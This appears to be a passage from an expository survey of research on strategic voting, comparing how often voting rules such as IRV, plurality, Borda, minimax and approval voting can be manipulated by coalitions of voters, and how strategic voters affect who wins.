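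*Robustness of Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting Rules* (Faliszewski, Gawron and Kusek, 2026) examines how much a single approval can change an elected committee. If the candidates with the most approvals win, adding or removing one approval replaces at most one member. Under several rules that aim to represent more of the electorate, it can replace the whole committee. One of these, the Chamberlin–Courant rule, picks the committee that gives the most voters at least one member they approve of. Suppose four voters approve of A and C, A and D, B and C, and B and D respectively, while a fifth approves of nobody. For two seats, A and B satisfy four voters, as do C and D, and officials break the tie in favour of A and B. If the fifth voter now approves of C, then C and D satisfy all five voters and take both seats.

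The paper also finds that computing how many approvals must change to alter the result is easy when the most approved candidates win, but NP-hard under Chamberlin–Courant and the proportional rules it studies. A city that wants a representative committee may therefore have to accept results that are more sensitive to single ballots and whose robustness is harder to check.

In participatory budgeting, residents vote on which local projects a city should fund. Researchers use bribery calculations to show the proposers of a rejected project how close it came to being funded, for instance by working out how many more supporters it needed. *Robustness of Participatory Budgeting Outcomes* (2023) tests real city votes, some with as many as 150 projects, by adding random errors to the ballots, because exact calculation would take too long.

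*Participatory Budgeting Project Strength via Candidate Control* (Faliszewski, Janeczko and colleagues, 2026) instead counts how many competing projects would have to be removed for a rejected one to get funding. Computing this number is NP-hard under two rules that aim for proportional results, even when all projects cost the same. It is easy when the city funds projects in order of approvals, skipping any it can't afford, as long as costs are small numbers. Even under this rule, removing a competitor can make a project lose its funding. Suppose a city has two million euros, and three projects cost one, two and one million and have three, two and one approvals respectively. The city funds the first and third. Without the first, it would spend everything on the second, and the third would get nothing.

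## Choosing the rule that is least often manipulable

A city could choose its voting rule by listing properties it wants, such as independence of clones, and checking which rules have them. Green-Armytage and colleagues think such lists are valuable, but say they do not show how often a failure would cause trouble in real elections. Since every practical rule is sometimes manipulable, they propose instead to generate many elections, check in each one whether voters could gain by casting false ballots, and favour the rules where this is possible least often.

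The fewer the opportunities, the less reason voters have to consider false ballots, and the stronger the result's claim to be legitimate.

### One voter or a coalition

Kelly (1993), in *Almost all social choice rules are highly manipulable, but a few aren't*, compared rules by counting the profiles on which at least one voter could gain by lying. Kelly chose this count after finding problems with other measures. One was whether other voters could deter a manipulator by threatening to retaliate, but nobody had found a manipulable rule that such threats made safe. Another was whether voters could manipulate a rule using only small lies. This fails to separate the rules, because every manipulable rule has some profile on which a voter can gain by swapping two neighbouring candidates. A third was how much a manipulator has to know, which nobody had managed to define precisely.

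With two voters and three candidates there are 36 profiles. Suppose one voter ranks A>B>C, the other ranks B>A>C, and ties go to the alphabetically first candidate. Under the Borda rule A and B tie on three points, so A wins, but the second voter can elect B by voting B>C>A. Kelly found that the Borda rule is manipulable in this way on 14 of the 36 profiles. He compared this with 50,000 rules generated by picking a winner at random for each profile, discarding dictatorships and rules under which fewer than three candidates could win. On average these rules were manipulable on 31 profiles, and only one did as well as the Borda rule.

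This comparison makes the Borda rule look better than it should, because most randomly generated rules are absurd. When Kelly admitted only rules that never elect someone whom both voters rank below another candidate, the average fell to 16.5. Among rules under which moving the winner up a ballot never makes the winner lose, it was 13.4, slightly below Borda's count. The lowest counts belong to rules that nobody would want. Kelly printed one for three voters, manipulable on only five of 216 profiles, to show how poor such rules are. Counting manipulable profiles can therefore help only in choosing among rules that are acceptable on other grounds.

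Nitzan (1985), in *The vulnerability of point-voting schemes to preference variation and strategic manipulation*, had already used the single-voter measure. He compared plurality, the Borda rule and a scheme that lets voters distribute points freely. He assumed Impartial Culture, a model that draws each voter's ranking independently and uniformly at random. He found a reliable order among the three only when there were few voters, and plurality was then the least often manipulable.

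*The Strategy of Single Transferable Vote* (Carrasco, McLennan and colleagues, 2025) applies the single-voter measure to large electorates with three or four candidates and finds IRV the least manipulable of the rules it compares. It also finds that a lone voter's most common opportunity to manipulate IRV arises when three candidates remain and the voter can help a weak rival reach the final, who then loses to someone the voter prefers.

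In a large electorate, a lone voter can very rarely manipulate the result under any familiar rule. Slinko's *How the Size of a Coalition Affects Its Chances* gives figures for three candidates, assuming that every division of the voters among the six possible rankings is equally likely. Under the Borda rule, the chance that at least one voter can manipulate the result alone is about 25/(12n) for n voters, or 0.02 per cent in an electorate of 10,000. If coalitions of any size can form, the chance of manipulation approaches about a half under the Borda rule as the electorate grows, 7/24 (29 per cent) under plurality and 3/16 (19 per cent) under Copeland's rule.

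Plurality is almost perfectly safe in a national election when only lone voters are considered, even though thousands of people may desert a minor party to stop somebody worse. Researchers who study large elections therefore usually prefer the CM rate, which allows for coalitions of any size. John Chamberlin estimated it by simulation in 1985 for four candidates. He compared plurality, Borda, IRV and Coombs (which works like IRV but eliminates the candidate with the most last places), and found that Borda was manipulable most often and IRV least. In *The vulnerability of four social choice functions to coalitional manipulation of preferences* (1994), Lepelley and Mbih calculated exact rates for three candidates and found that, as the electorate grows, the rate approaches 11 per cent for the two-round system and more than 51 per cent for veto.

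### How a program tests an election

Trying every combination of ballots in every election would take far too long, so Green-Armytage uses a procedure with the same outline for every rule:

1. Find W, the winner when everyone votes sincerely.
2. Choose another candidate, Q, and gather all the voters who truly prefer Q to W.
3. Determine whether they could elect Q by changing their ballots while everyone else votes sincerely. If so, the election is manipulable.
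4. If not, repeat with the next candidate.

The program does not need to examine smaller groups. If some of these voters could elect Q, the whole group could too, because the others can leave their ballots as they are.

Only the third step depends on the rule. Under plurality, the program has everyone in the group vote for Q and checks whether Q wins. Under approval voting, it has them approve only Q, and under range voting, it has them give Q the top score and every other candidate the bottom score. No other ballots could help Q more, so one check is enough.

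The two-round system takes more work because Q also needs an opponent it can beat in the runoff. For each such opponent, the program checks whether the group can divide its first-round votes so that Q and that opponent finish in the top two. Under IRV, it checks every order of elimination that leaves Q as the winner, which means two orders with three candidates and 120 with six. In each round, it checks whether the group can bring about the required elimination. It also tracks which of the group's ballots already count for other candidates, since those ballots can't transfer until those candidates are eliminated.

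For minimax, the group ranks Q first, which is all it can do to reduce Q's worst defeat. The program then looks for a way to give every other candidate a worse defeat than Q's. For the Borda rule, it distributes the lower positions on the group's ballots so that no rival outscores Q.

In *Exact results on manipulability of positional voting rules*, Pritchard and Wilson (2007) derived precise conditions for manipulability in three-candidate elections under plurality, the Borda rule and other rules that award points for each position. Their algorithm also finds the smallest coalition that could manipulate the result.

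### Where the elections come from

Calculating a CM rate requires a source of profiles, and researchers have used several. Impartial Culture is the simplest, but it produces near-ties. If 600 voters divide equally among the six rankings of three candidates, and one more voter ranks A>B>C, A wins under plurality by 201 votes to 200 and 200. But the 300 voters who prefer B to A can easily elect B by all voting for B. In Green-Armytage's simulations with 999 voters and three candidates, plurality, the Borda rule, minimax, Coombs, approval and range voting were manipulable almost every time under this model. IRV and the two-round system were manipulable only 17 per cent of the time, because a narrow leader like A is often a Super Condorcet Winner. Real elections are rarely so close, and most researchers accept that the model is unrealistic.

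Slinko's figures assume impartial anonymous culture, which treats every possible division of the voters among the rankings as equally likely. Lopsided results are more likely under this assumption than under impartial culture. With a hundred voters and two candidates, the probability of an exact tie is about 8 per cent under impartial culture and 1 per cent under impartial anonymous culture.

In a spatial model, voters and candidates have random positions in a space with one or more dimensions, each representing a political issue, and voters prefer the candidates closest to them. With one dimension, preferences are always single-peaked, which does not match how people rank politicians.

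Green-Armytage and colleagues used surveys in which voters rated actual politicians. They took 610 surveys from 1977 to 2008 from the Politbarometer, a roughly monthly survey of German voters, and made a three-candidate election out of every trio of politicians in each, using the respondents who had rated all three. A survey with 11 politicians gives 165 elections, and the 610 surveys gave 126,637 in total. They built another 847 from the American National Election Studies, which asks Americans to rate politicians from 0 to 100.

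Respondents had no obvious reason to lie, which is an advantage over real ballots. But the elections were hypothetical, and people may rate politicians differently outside a campaign than at the end of one. The number of German elections also overstates the amount of evidence, because the same thousand or so people and the same few politicians appear in many of the elections from each survey.

### Fifty-four rules compared

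Green-Armytage and colleagues tested 54 rules on these two sets of surveys and on four models: Impartial Culture, impartial anonymous culture, and spatial models with one and with eight dimensions. For each model they generated 30,000 elections with 99 voters. Many of the rules belong to two families. The first gives one point for first place and between zero and one point for second, so it ranges from plurality through the Borda rule to veto. The second eliminates the candidate with the lowest score on the same scale, and ranges from IRV to Coombs. They also tested both families with a Condorcet step added, as well as minimax, several rules based on ratings, and the random ballot.

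They recorded two figures for each rule. The first is the share of elections in which no group could gain by voting insincerely, which is 100 per cent minus the CM rate. The second is efficiency, the share of elections in which sincere voting elects the candidate with the highest total satisfaction across all voters. Suppose 51 people rate A at 60 and B at 50, while 49 rate A at 0 and B at 100. A majority prefers A, but the ratings add up to 3,060 for A and 7,450 for B, so this election counts towards a rule's efficiency only if sincere voting elects B.

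The German surveys gave these results for some of the best-known rules:

| Rule | Not manipulable (%) | Efficiency (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ballot | 100.0 | 51.8 |
| IRV | 98.0 | 94.5 |
| Condorcet-IRV | 98.0 | 95.2 |
| Minimax | 84.6 | 95.2 |
| Plurality | 77.5 | 90.3 |
| Approval voting | 71.9 | 95.4 |
| Range voting, scores stretched to fill the scale | 70.3 | 95.5 |
| Coombs | 65.7 | 94.9 |
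| Borda | 62.3 | 95.4 |
| Veto | 55.1 | 87.7 |
| Range voting, scores as reported | 18.1 | 100.0 |

With three candidates, the two-round system gives the same results as IRV, and Schulze and ranked pairs the same as minimax.

Range voting has perfect efficiency by construction, because the researchers use the ratings to measure satisfaction and the rule adds them up. Its low resistance also depends on how sincere voters use the scale, since those who use only the middle have room to exaggerate. If each voter's ratings are first stretched so that the favourite gets the maximum and the least-liked candidate the minimum, resistance rises from 18 to 70 per cent.

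Apart from plurality, veto, the random ballot and range voting with scores as reported, the rules in the table are within about one percentage point of each other on efficiency, but they differ widely in resistance. Condorcet-IRV is two points less resistant than the random ballot and 43 points more efficient. The Borda rule is 36 points less resistant than Condorcet-IRV and about a quarter of a point more efficient. Green-Armytage and colleagues conclude that Condorcet-IRV offers the best combination of resistance and efficiency, though they suggest that range voting might suit close friends choosing a restaurant, who can trust each other to be honest.

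The efficiency scores call for some caution because nobody knows whether one person's rating of 80 represents the same satisfaction as another's. The scores also assume sincere voting, which is least plausible under the rules that most often reward insincerity. The researchers make this point, which counts against the Borda rule in particular because Borda's small advantage in efficiency could easily disappear if voters began to bury their favourites' rivals.

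Resistance scores were similar in the American surveys, impartial anonymous culture and the eight-dimensional model. In all three, IRV and Condorcet-IRV scored higher than every other rule except the random ballot. In the one-dimensional model, however, veto with a Condorcet step resisted manipulation more often than IRV did, and under impartial culture most rules were almost always manipulable. Earlier counts also put IRV first. One by Nicolaus Tideman, using data from 87 elections, placed it ahead of minimax, the two-round system, plurality, Borda, range and approval voting, in that order. Researchers have since run similar tests on Netflix film ratings and on ranked ballots collected by FairVote, an American group that campaigns for IRV.

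### Which false ballots work

In the earlier study, Green-Armytage compared eight rules with varying numbers of candidates. He separated elections that a group could manipulate by compromising alone from those it could manipulate by burying alone. He also counted how often a losing candidate could get a better result by leaving the race, and how often a non-candidate could get a better result by entering and losing.

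The table gives his results as percentages of elections in a four-dimensional spatial model with 99 voters. Each election has five candidates, except in the last column, where two are standing and five others could enter.

| Rule | Any false ballots | Compromising alone | Burying alone | Gain by leaving | Gain by entering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRV | 11.8 | 6.6 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.1 |
| Two-round system | 21.9 | 9.3 | 0 | 9.3 | 0.1 |
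| Minimax | 40.9 | 0.8 | 28.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Plurality | 59.5 | 59.4 | 0 | 25.1 | 0.8 |
| Approval voting | 78.3 | 15.2 | 73.5 | not tested | not tested |
| Coombs | 80.7 | 0 | 78.4 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Borda | 83.4 | 30.8 | 54.9 | 1.3 | 5.9 |
| Range voting | 84.3 | 29.8 | 78.7 | not tested | not tested |

Plurality and minimax both fall in the middle on the overall measure, but for opposite reasons. Almost all the opportunities for manipulation under plurality involve compromising. Under minimax, compromising is useless whenever there is a Condorcet winner, W. Voters who would prefer another candidate, Q, already rank Q above W, so moving Q higher doesn't affect the contest between the two, and W still beats everyone else. Burying W can work because it changes how W does against other candidates. A reformer who mainly wants voters to be able to support their real favourites therefore has more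 reason to choose minimax than its CM rate suggests.

Under most rules, a group that can manipulate an election rarely needs a complicated strategy. Green-Armytage also tested a single plan, in which everyone who prefers Q to W ranks Q first and W last. Averaged over his three sources of elections, this worked in at least 96 per cent of the manipulable cases under every rule except IRV (67 per cent) and the two-round system (55 per cent). He suggests that many of the remaining cases require some voters to support a weak candidate whom Q can beat in the final. The group has to give that candidate the right number of votes, since too many could eliminate Q.

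IRV's advantage shrinks as candidates are added. In the American surveys, the CM rate rose from 3 per cent with three candidates to 22 per cent with six under IRV, from 28 to 57 per cent under minimax, and from 55 to 92 per cent under the Borda rule. In the spatial model with 20 candidates, the simple plan alone worked half the time against IRV and 71 per cent of the time against minimax; with 30 candidates, it worked 72 and 76 per cent of the time. In a crowded field, choosing between IRV and minimax has little effect on how often manipulation is possible.

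### Losing candidates who enter or leave

The last two columns of the table assume that voters are sincere and that candidates have preferences too. Each candidate has a position in the same space as the voters and would rather see a nearby rival win than a distant one.

In a quarter of the five-candidate elections under plurality, a losing candidate could bring about a better result by withdrawing. Green-Armytage sees political parties partly as a way of organising such withdrawals, since a primary leaves one candidate to collect the votes that several similar ones would have split. He suggests that this pressure on candidates to withdraw, together with the pressure on voters to compromise, may largely explain Duverger's law, the tendency of countries using plurality to have two dominant parties. IRV reduces the pressure to withdraw when there are few candidates, but not when there are very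 many. With 35 candidates, some loser had a reason to withdraw in about 65 per cent of elections under each of plurality, the two-round system and IRV, compared with 3 per cent under the Borda rule and 2 per cent under minimax.

The Borda rule gives candidates the opposite incentive. When two candidates were standing and 35 others could join, the share of elections in which an outsider could improve the result by entering and losing was 14 per cent under the Borda rule, 3 per cent under plurality and less than 1 per cent under IRV. Such entrants help an ally, as a clone does.

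The simulation counts only entries that the entrant would welcome, and a spoiler's entry tends to hurt the spoiler's own side. Plurality's low entry figures are therefore not evidence that spoilers are rare under it. An organiser who pays for a decoy, as in Florida, has different preferences from a candidate who believes in the platform. Because the figures measure only the incentive for sincere politicians to run, they are a poor guide to how well a rule would withstand control by adding candidates.

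Green-Armytage left approval and range voting out of this part because, under these rules, losing candidates cannot affect the result if voters' ratings stay the same whoever stands.

### What the count leaves out

Green-Armytage and colleagues list several things that a finer measure might take into account:

- how much satisfaction voters would lose if the manipulation succeeded;
- how large a coalition it needs, as a share of all voters or of those who would gain;
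- how much room for error the coalition has, including the risk that its plan backfires;
- how easily other voters could block it;
- whether the members care enough about the difference between the candidates to bother;
- whether some members would be tempted to switch to yet another candidate whom the rest dislike.

They kept the simple count because it is transparent, needs no assumptions beyond the source of the elections, and allows comparison with earlier work. They say that it measures the possibility of manipulation, not how often people would attempt it, but they think it reasonable to expect more manipulation where there are more opportunities, other things being equal.

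Voting rules also differ in how large a coalition must be to manipulate the result. Chamberlin, Coombs and Cohen (1984), in *An empirical study of some election systems*, examined ballots from five presidential elections of the American Psychological Association, each with more than 11,000 voters. Many voters had ranked only some of the candidates, so the researchers completed the ballots in two ways, which gave ten cases. For each case, they worked out the smallest coalition that could change the result to its own advantage. Their figures appear in *Data on Manipulability*, a page on Accurate Democracy, a campaign site for Condorcet-IRV.

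Every rule they tested except IRV was manipulable in all ten cases, so the Borda rule and minimax tie on a simple count. But in 1976, manipulating the Borda rule took between 9 and 19 per cent of the voters who stood to gain, depending on how the researchers completed the ballots, while manipulating minimax took between 63 and 92 per cent. It is hard to imagine thousands of psychologists agreeing to bury a candidate with as few holdouts as minimax would require.

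IRV was not manipulable in nine of the ten cases. In the tenth, from 1978, a coalition of 35 of the 15,285 voters could have changed the winner. Each of the other eight rules required a larger coalition on the same ballots. The 35 voters would still have needed to know exactly which candidate to support.

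## Judging rules by who wins when voters are strategic

Every opportunity for a successful false ballot counts against a rule in its CM rate, whoever wins as a result. But in electorate 1, C's voters use false ballots under plurality to replace A with B, the Condorcet winner, and in electorate 2, A's voters do the same under IRV to replace C with B. Some researchers therefore think CM rates measure the wrong thing. They assume voters will respond to the polls, and compare rules by who wins after they do.

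This approach is easier to accept if strategic voting is not wrong in itself.

### A defence of manipulation

*In Praise of Manipulation* (Dowding and van Hees, 2006) argues that manipulation as such should not worry democrats. It answers two kinds of objection, one about dishonesty and one about unequal knowledge.

Dowding and van Hees discuss whether strategic voting is dishonest using the American presidential election of 2000, when some people who liked Ralph Nader best voted for Al Gore to stop George W. Bush. The two writers see nothing insincere in this, because these voters wanted the person they voted for to win, just as someone who buys beer because they cannot afford champagne is not lying about their tastes.

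A group manipulates sincerely if its members move a candidate to the top of their ballots, leave the rest of their rankings unchanged, and thereby elect that candidate, whom they all prefer to the original winner. There must also be no other way for them to vote that would elect someone they all like even better. This definition includes some cases of compromising but excludes burying.

Dowding and van Hees then prove which rules allow a sincere manipulation whenever they allow any manipulation. These are the rules under which a winner still wins after some voters change their ballots to rank that winner first, however they order the other candidates. Plurality meets this condition, but the Borda rule fails it in electorate 1. A wins when A's voters bury B by voting A>C>B, but B wins if they go back to A>B>C, even though A is still at the top of their ballots. IRV also fails, as in the earlier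 example of a voter who could make P win only by ranking B first. Dowding and van Hees conclude that anyone who objects only to insincerity has a strong argument for plurality.

One reply to the champagne comparison is that a candidate may be out of reach only because supporters think so and vote for someone else, whereas the price of champagne does not depend on whether a shopper expects to afford it. Dowding and van Hees accept that other people's choices can limit what is feasible, and compare such voting to not queuing for a book that will sell out. The reply shows that voters may compromise because of a mistaken belief, but not that compromising is dishonest.

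The objections about knowledge come from Mark Satterthwaite's 1973 doctoral thesis. He argues that strategic voting gives well-informed voters an advantage and wastes effort, as Conitzer and Walsh also say. He adds that it gives people reason to hide their preferences and makes politicians' voting records harder to interpret and results harder to predict.

Dowding and van Hees answer that the fault lies in unequal information. They think the chance to vote strategically is good for democracy because it gives citizens a reason to learn how their voting system works and what other people want. Each of Nader's supporters still cast a single vote, even though they may seem to have had two candidates while everybody else had one. Voters can hide their preferences even when there are only two candidates and no false ballot can help. Bush's supporters, for example, could have pretended to back Gore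 so that Gore's real supporters felt safe staying at home.

They regard unpredictability as perhaps the strongest of Satterthwaite's objections, and accept that the price of manipulation could be very high in some elections.

Their answer on unequal advantage is less convincing than their answer on dishonesty. An incentive to learn does little for people who don't have time to learn, and survey research suggests that richer voters in Britain vote more strategically than poorer ones. The defence of compromising also doesn't answer the charge that burying is insincere.

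### Voting equilibrium

If voters respond to a poll, the next poll will be different, and they may respond again. *A Theory of Voting Equilibria* (Myerson and Weber, 1993) describes where this process can stop. In a voting equilibrium, voters act on their preferences and their beliefs about which pairs of candidates might be in a close race, and the result justifies those beliefs. Myerson and Weber prove that an equilibrium always exists, though there may be several.

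Robert Weber explains the idea further in *Approval Voting*. He is not neutral, since he proposed approval voting as a graduate student, after candidates he supported lost two elections in which similar candidates split the vote. In his example, 30 voters rate X at 10, Y at 9 and Z at 0. Another 30 rate Y at 10, X at 9 and Z at 0. The remaining 40 rate Z at 10 and both X and Y at 0.

| Rule | Equilibrium | X | Y | Z |
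|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | The majority unites behind X | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Plurality | The majority unites behind Y | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Plurality | The majority splits | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| Approval | X leads | 60 | 30 | 40 |
| Approval | Y leads | 30 | 60 | 40 |
| Approval | Three-way race | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Borda | Three-way race | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Under plurality, Z can win even though 60 voters rate Z at 0. If X and Y are tied in the polls, neither candidate's supporters have a reason to switch to the other, so X and Y stay tied and both lose. Approval voting has no equilibrium in which Z is the only likely winner, because if Z were ahead, all 60 voters would approve of both X and Y.

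The three-way race under approval voting depends on majority voters being indifferent about approving of their second choice. A voter who likes X best gains 9 by also approving of Y if that makes Y beat Z, but loses 1 if it makes Y beat X. The voter is therefore indifferent when a close race between X and Y is nine times as likely as one between Y and Z. In this equilibrium, a third of the majority approve of both X and Y and the rest approve only of their favourite. Under the Borda rule, every equilibrium is a three-way race. Some of the majority give their middle point to Z, whom they all rate at 0, to avoid helping their favourite's closest rival.

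Voters' beliefs about the candidates' chances can therefore decide the election even when nobody's preferences change. Myerson and Weber distinguish campaigning that tries to change voters' preferences from campaigning that tries only to change who they think can win.

### The leader rule for approval voting

Approval voters need to decide how far down their ranking to approve. Laslier derived a simple rule for this in *Strategic approval voting in a large electorate* (2006) and named it in *The Leader Rule* (2009). The voter approves of every candidate they prefer to the front-runner, and also approves of the front-runner if they prefer that candidate to the runner-up.

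In electorate 1, suppose polls put B first and A second. A's 46 voters approve only of A, and B's 44 approve only of B. C's ten voters, who prefer C to B and B to A, approve of both C and B. The totals are 46 for A, 54 for B and 10 for C, so B, the Condorcet winner, wins, and the result matches the order in the polls. The totals would be the same if the polls put A first and B second, as a sincere plurality vote would.

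To justify the rule, Laslier assumes that each approval has the same small chance of going unrecorded, independently of the others. An approval matters only if it makes or breaks a tie for first place. In a large electorate such ties are very rare, but some are far rarer than others. If a trailing candidate ties for first, it is almost certainly with the front-runner, so a voter should approve of any trailing candidate they prefer to the front-runner. If the front-runner ties with anyone, it is almost certainly with the runner-up.

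This favours the Condorcet winner. Every voter approves of either the front-runner or the runner-up, but never both, so their two totals add up to 100 per cent of the electorate. If the front-runner does come first, the runner-up must have less than half, and every other candidate has less still. Each rival's total is the share of voters who prefer that rival to the front-runner, so the front-runner beats everyone head to head.

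Any equilibrium without ties therefore elects a Condorcet winner. Laslier also proves that when there is a Condorcet winner with a single strongest challenger, exactly one equilibrium exists and it elects the Condorcet winner. These results require a large electorate in which all voters follow the rule and agree on who is first and second.

Without a Condorcet winner, the polls may never settle. Suppose 35 voters rank A>B>C, 33 rank B>C>A and 32 rank C>A>B. If everyone keeps applying the leader rule to the latest poll, C overtakes A, B overtakes C, A overtakes B, and the cycle repeats. The leader rule also doesn't specify how to vote after a tie. For example, if a poll in electorate 1 put C first and A second, A and B would then get 90 approvals each.

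The assumption about errors also matters. In *Voter coordination in elections*, Durand, Macé and Núñez (2023) instead assume that voters are unsure how many people will turn out. Suppose 40 per cent of the voters approve only of A, 40 per cent only of B and 20 per cent only of C. If C catches up with A, B is probably still ahead of both, so C can tie for first only if B's turnout collapses too. A tie between C and A is then about as improbable as one between C and B, and voters cannot ignore either. Voters whose second choice is C have to consider how much they like C, which they never have to do under the leader rule.

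In this model, Durand and colleagues prove that whenever there is a Condorcet winner, approval voting has an equilibrium that elects that candidate, though it may also have equilibria that elect someone else. They generated 10,000 random profiles and searched for equilibria that do not depend on the strength of voters' preferences. Such equilibria elected someone else in only 0.1 per cent of the profiles that had a Condorcet winner.

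### Voters who revise their ballots

An equilibrium is of little use if voters cannot reach it. In research on iterative voting, voters see the current ballots and revise their own in turn until nobody wants to change. Suppose a committee of ten uses plurality and breaks ties alphabetically. Four members rank A>B>C, four rank B>A>C and two rank C>B>A. A wins at first, but one of C's supporters switches to B. B then wins 5 to 4, and no voter can get a better result by switching. Reshef Meir and co-authors found that, in small electorates, whether this process settles under plurality depends on how ties are broken.

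The process would never begin in electorate 1, because no single voter can change the result. For it to begin in a large election, voters have to respond to polls as if their votes might matter.

Durand and colleagues simulated long campaigns of this kind with three candidates. In each of 10,000 elections, they randomly drew the share of voters holding each of the six possible rankings and began with a random poll unrelated to those rankings. After each new poll, some voters switched to the ballot that would serve them best according to an average of the polls so far, weighted toward recent ones. Each campaign ended when the polls settled or after 1,000 rounds.

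| Rule | Condorcet winner elected, where one exists (%) | Polls settle, all elections (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Approval voting | 99.96 | 95.2 |
| Plurality | 66.1 | 100 |
| Veto | 49.5 | 0 |

Under plurality, the first poll largely decides the outcome. Voters who revise their ballots choose between the two candidates most likely, based on that poll, to tie for first, and a third of the time the Condorcet winner is not one of them. Under veto, voters rank last whichever of the two front-runners they like less, which pushes the third candidate ahead of both, and the polls then change again.

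Approval voting kept a clear lead even when half the voters ignored the polls and approved only their favourite. Its winner was almost always the only candidate approved by a majority.

The random first poll puts plurality at a disadvantage, since early polls usually bear some relation to what voters want. Durand and colleagues defend it on the grounds that opinions change during a campaign and that early primaries may take place in unrepresentative areas. A more serious limitation is that they compare approval voting only with plurality and veto, which are among the easiest rules to outperform, although their paper is subtitled "a case for approval voting". They leave out Condorcet rules, so the simulation does not show how often strategic voters would stop those rules from electing the Condorcet winner. They exclude IRV partly because of an experiment in which voters found its strategy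 too complicated and mostly voted sincerely, so IRV could miss the Condorcet winner. If so, IRV's resistance to strategic voting stops voters from correcting a poor result.

### How strategic voting conveys strength of feeling

A ranking doesn't show whether a voter finds their second choice nearly as good as their first or nearly as bad as their last. Strategic voting reveals some of this, because voters are more likely to compromise on a second choice they like and to bury one they dislike. A candidate whom many people find acceptable should therefore gain more from strategic voting than one whom many dislike.

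Lehtinen (2007), in *The Borda rule is also intended for dishonest men*, simulated elections with 201 voters and three candidates, running 2,000 for each set of assumptions. Each voter received a slightly inaccurate report of the candidates' sincere Borda scores and voted strategically if the expected gain was large enough. Lehtinen measured how often the rule elected the candidate who gave voters the most total satisfaction. In some simulations, he made one candidate a well-liked second choice and another a poorly liked one.

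Strategic voting raised this figure under nearly all the assumptions. The exceptions occurred when voters acted on any expected gain, however small, so that about 60 per cent voted strategically, and when the candidates differed little in how much the voters who ranked them second liked them. Lehtinen considers it more realistic to assume that voters need a larger expected gain before they vote strategically, and under that assumption 10 to 12 per cent did so.

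Lehtinen also tested Dowding and van Hees's distinction by allowing only one tactic at a time. Compromising alone raised total satisfaction whatever the pattern of preferences, while burying alone did so only when second-choice voters felt very differently about the candidates. This gives some support to the view that burying is the more harmful tactic, though Lehtinen finds it hard to say which of the two the results favour.

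In *The welfare consequences of strategic behaviour under approval and plurality voting*, Lehtinen (2008) used a similar design with 2,001 voters. Approval voting often elected the candidate with the highest total satisfaction whether or not voters used the polls, and strategic voting significantly improved plurality's record. In one set of elections, about 87 per cent of the voters whose second choice was the well-liked candidate also approved of that candidate, compared with about 50 per cent for an average candidate and 12 per cent for the poorly liked one. Lehtinen concludes that researchers should ask under which rules strategic voting does the most good, rather than which rules are least open to it, and he ranks approval voting first and plurality second.

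Judging rules by their winners requires a standard for judging the winners. In Lehtinen's simulations of the Borda rule, strategic voting increased total satisfaction, but the Condorcet winner won less often. He argues that the candidate with the highest total satisfaction should win even when someone else is the Condorcet winner, because voters' own behaviour shows that strength of feeling matters to them. Anyone who values electing the Condorcet winner for its own sake would take the same simulations as evidence that strategic voting does harm.

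### Dependence on strategies and polls

Critics of this approach reply that its results depend on what the researcher assumes voters believe and do. Lehtinen's own simulations support this. Plurality did much worse when voters knew only how many people ranked each candidate first, because they abandoned favourites who seemed to have no chance, even for a second choice they barely preferred to their last. It did almost as well as approval voting when voters also knew roughly how strongly others felt and refused to compromise on a candidate they disliked. Under approval voting, voters who trusted their information far too much often decided that their ballots could not matter and approved only of their favourites, so the results resembled those of plurality with sincere voters.

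Myatt (2007) similarly objects in *Theory of Strategic Voting* that equilibria in which plurality voters all settle on two candidates depend critically on the assumption that voters share common knowledge of the electoral situation. A CM rate also requires assumptions, but not a prediction of what voters will believe.

In electorate 1, the result under the leader rule depends heavily on the polls. B wins only if at least three of C's ten voters approve of B. If at least eight of them think C is in front, they will approve only of C, and B can do no better than tie with A. Under IRV, B wins electorate 1 without anyone needing a poll, but in electorate 2, A's voters would need some idea of the likely result to see that they should compromise.

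Voters can also mislead pollsters. Suppose a poll in electorate 1 asks people for their favourite, and 20 of A's 46 supporters claim to prefer C. The poll shows B on 44, C on 30 and A on 26. C's real supporters now believe the race is between B and C, so they follow the leader rule and approve only of C. A's supporters, who know the poll is wrong, approve only of A. A wins by 46 to 44, and every ballot is sincere in the sense that nobody approves of a candidate while leaving out one they like more.

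## Does hardness protect ordinary elections?

The supporters of A who misled the pollster needed only simple arithmetic to plan their deception. Bartholdi and colleagues hoped that some rules would make such planning too hard even for a computer. But NP-hardness concerns the worst case as the number of candidates grows. Most elections for a single office have few candidates, and the other ballots are not arranged to encode a logic puzzle.

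With five candidates, a lone voter has only 120 rankings to try. A coalition of a hundred could divide its ballots among those rankings in about 10^64 ways, but Green-Armytage's test for IRV checks only the 24 elimination orders in which a given candidate wins. When votes count equally and candidates are this few, NP-hardness is no obstacle to anyone who knows the other ballots. The dispute is about choices with more options, where hardness is useful only if hard cases are common.

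### False ballots chosen at random

An attacker who picks a false ballot at random has nothing to calculate. In *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011) worked out how often this would succeed with three candidates. They assume Impartial Culture, under which every ranking is equally likely. A randomly chosen voter replaces their ballot with another random ranking, and the attempt succeeds if the voter's original ranking puts the new winner above the old one.

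With n voters, the chance of success is at least Cε^6/n, where C is a fixed but extremely small number. The distance ε is the smallest share of profiles on which the winner would have to change to turn the rule into a dictatorship or a rule that lets only two candidates win. All the familiar rules are far from dictatorships. The rule that departs from voter 1's first choice on only one of 6^100 profiles is very close to one, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing about it.

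The proof starts with a rule that voters can rarely exploit by casting random false ballots. Under such a rule, where voters rank C can have little effect on whether A or B wins, because otherwise some voter could gain by lying. Friedgut and colleagues use the rule to build a procedure that compares candidates two at a time and rarely produces a cycle. They then apply a stronger version of Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem, which limits how a group can combine rankings by comparing pairs. The stronger version implies that their procedure is close to a dictatorship or nearly always puts the same candidate first or last. The original rule must then be close to a dictatorship or to a rule with only two possible winners.

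Friedgut and colleagues point out that this theorem has no bearing on computational hardness, because with three candidates there are only five false ballots to try. In *The Geometry of Manipulation*, Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009) proved a similar result for four or more candidates, which does bear on hardness. Their random false ballot is the voter's true ranking with only four neighbouring candidates reordered. A ballot with 20 candidates has 17 blocks of four neighbours, and each block has 23 other orders, so a voter could test every such change with at most 391 recounts, instead of trying 2.4 quintillion rankings.

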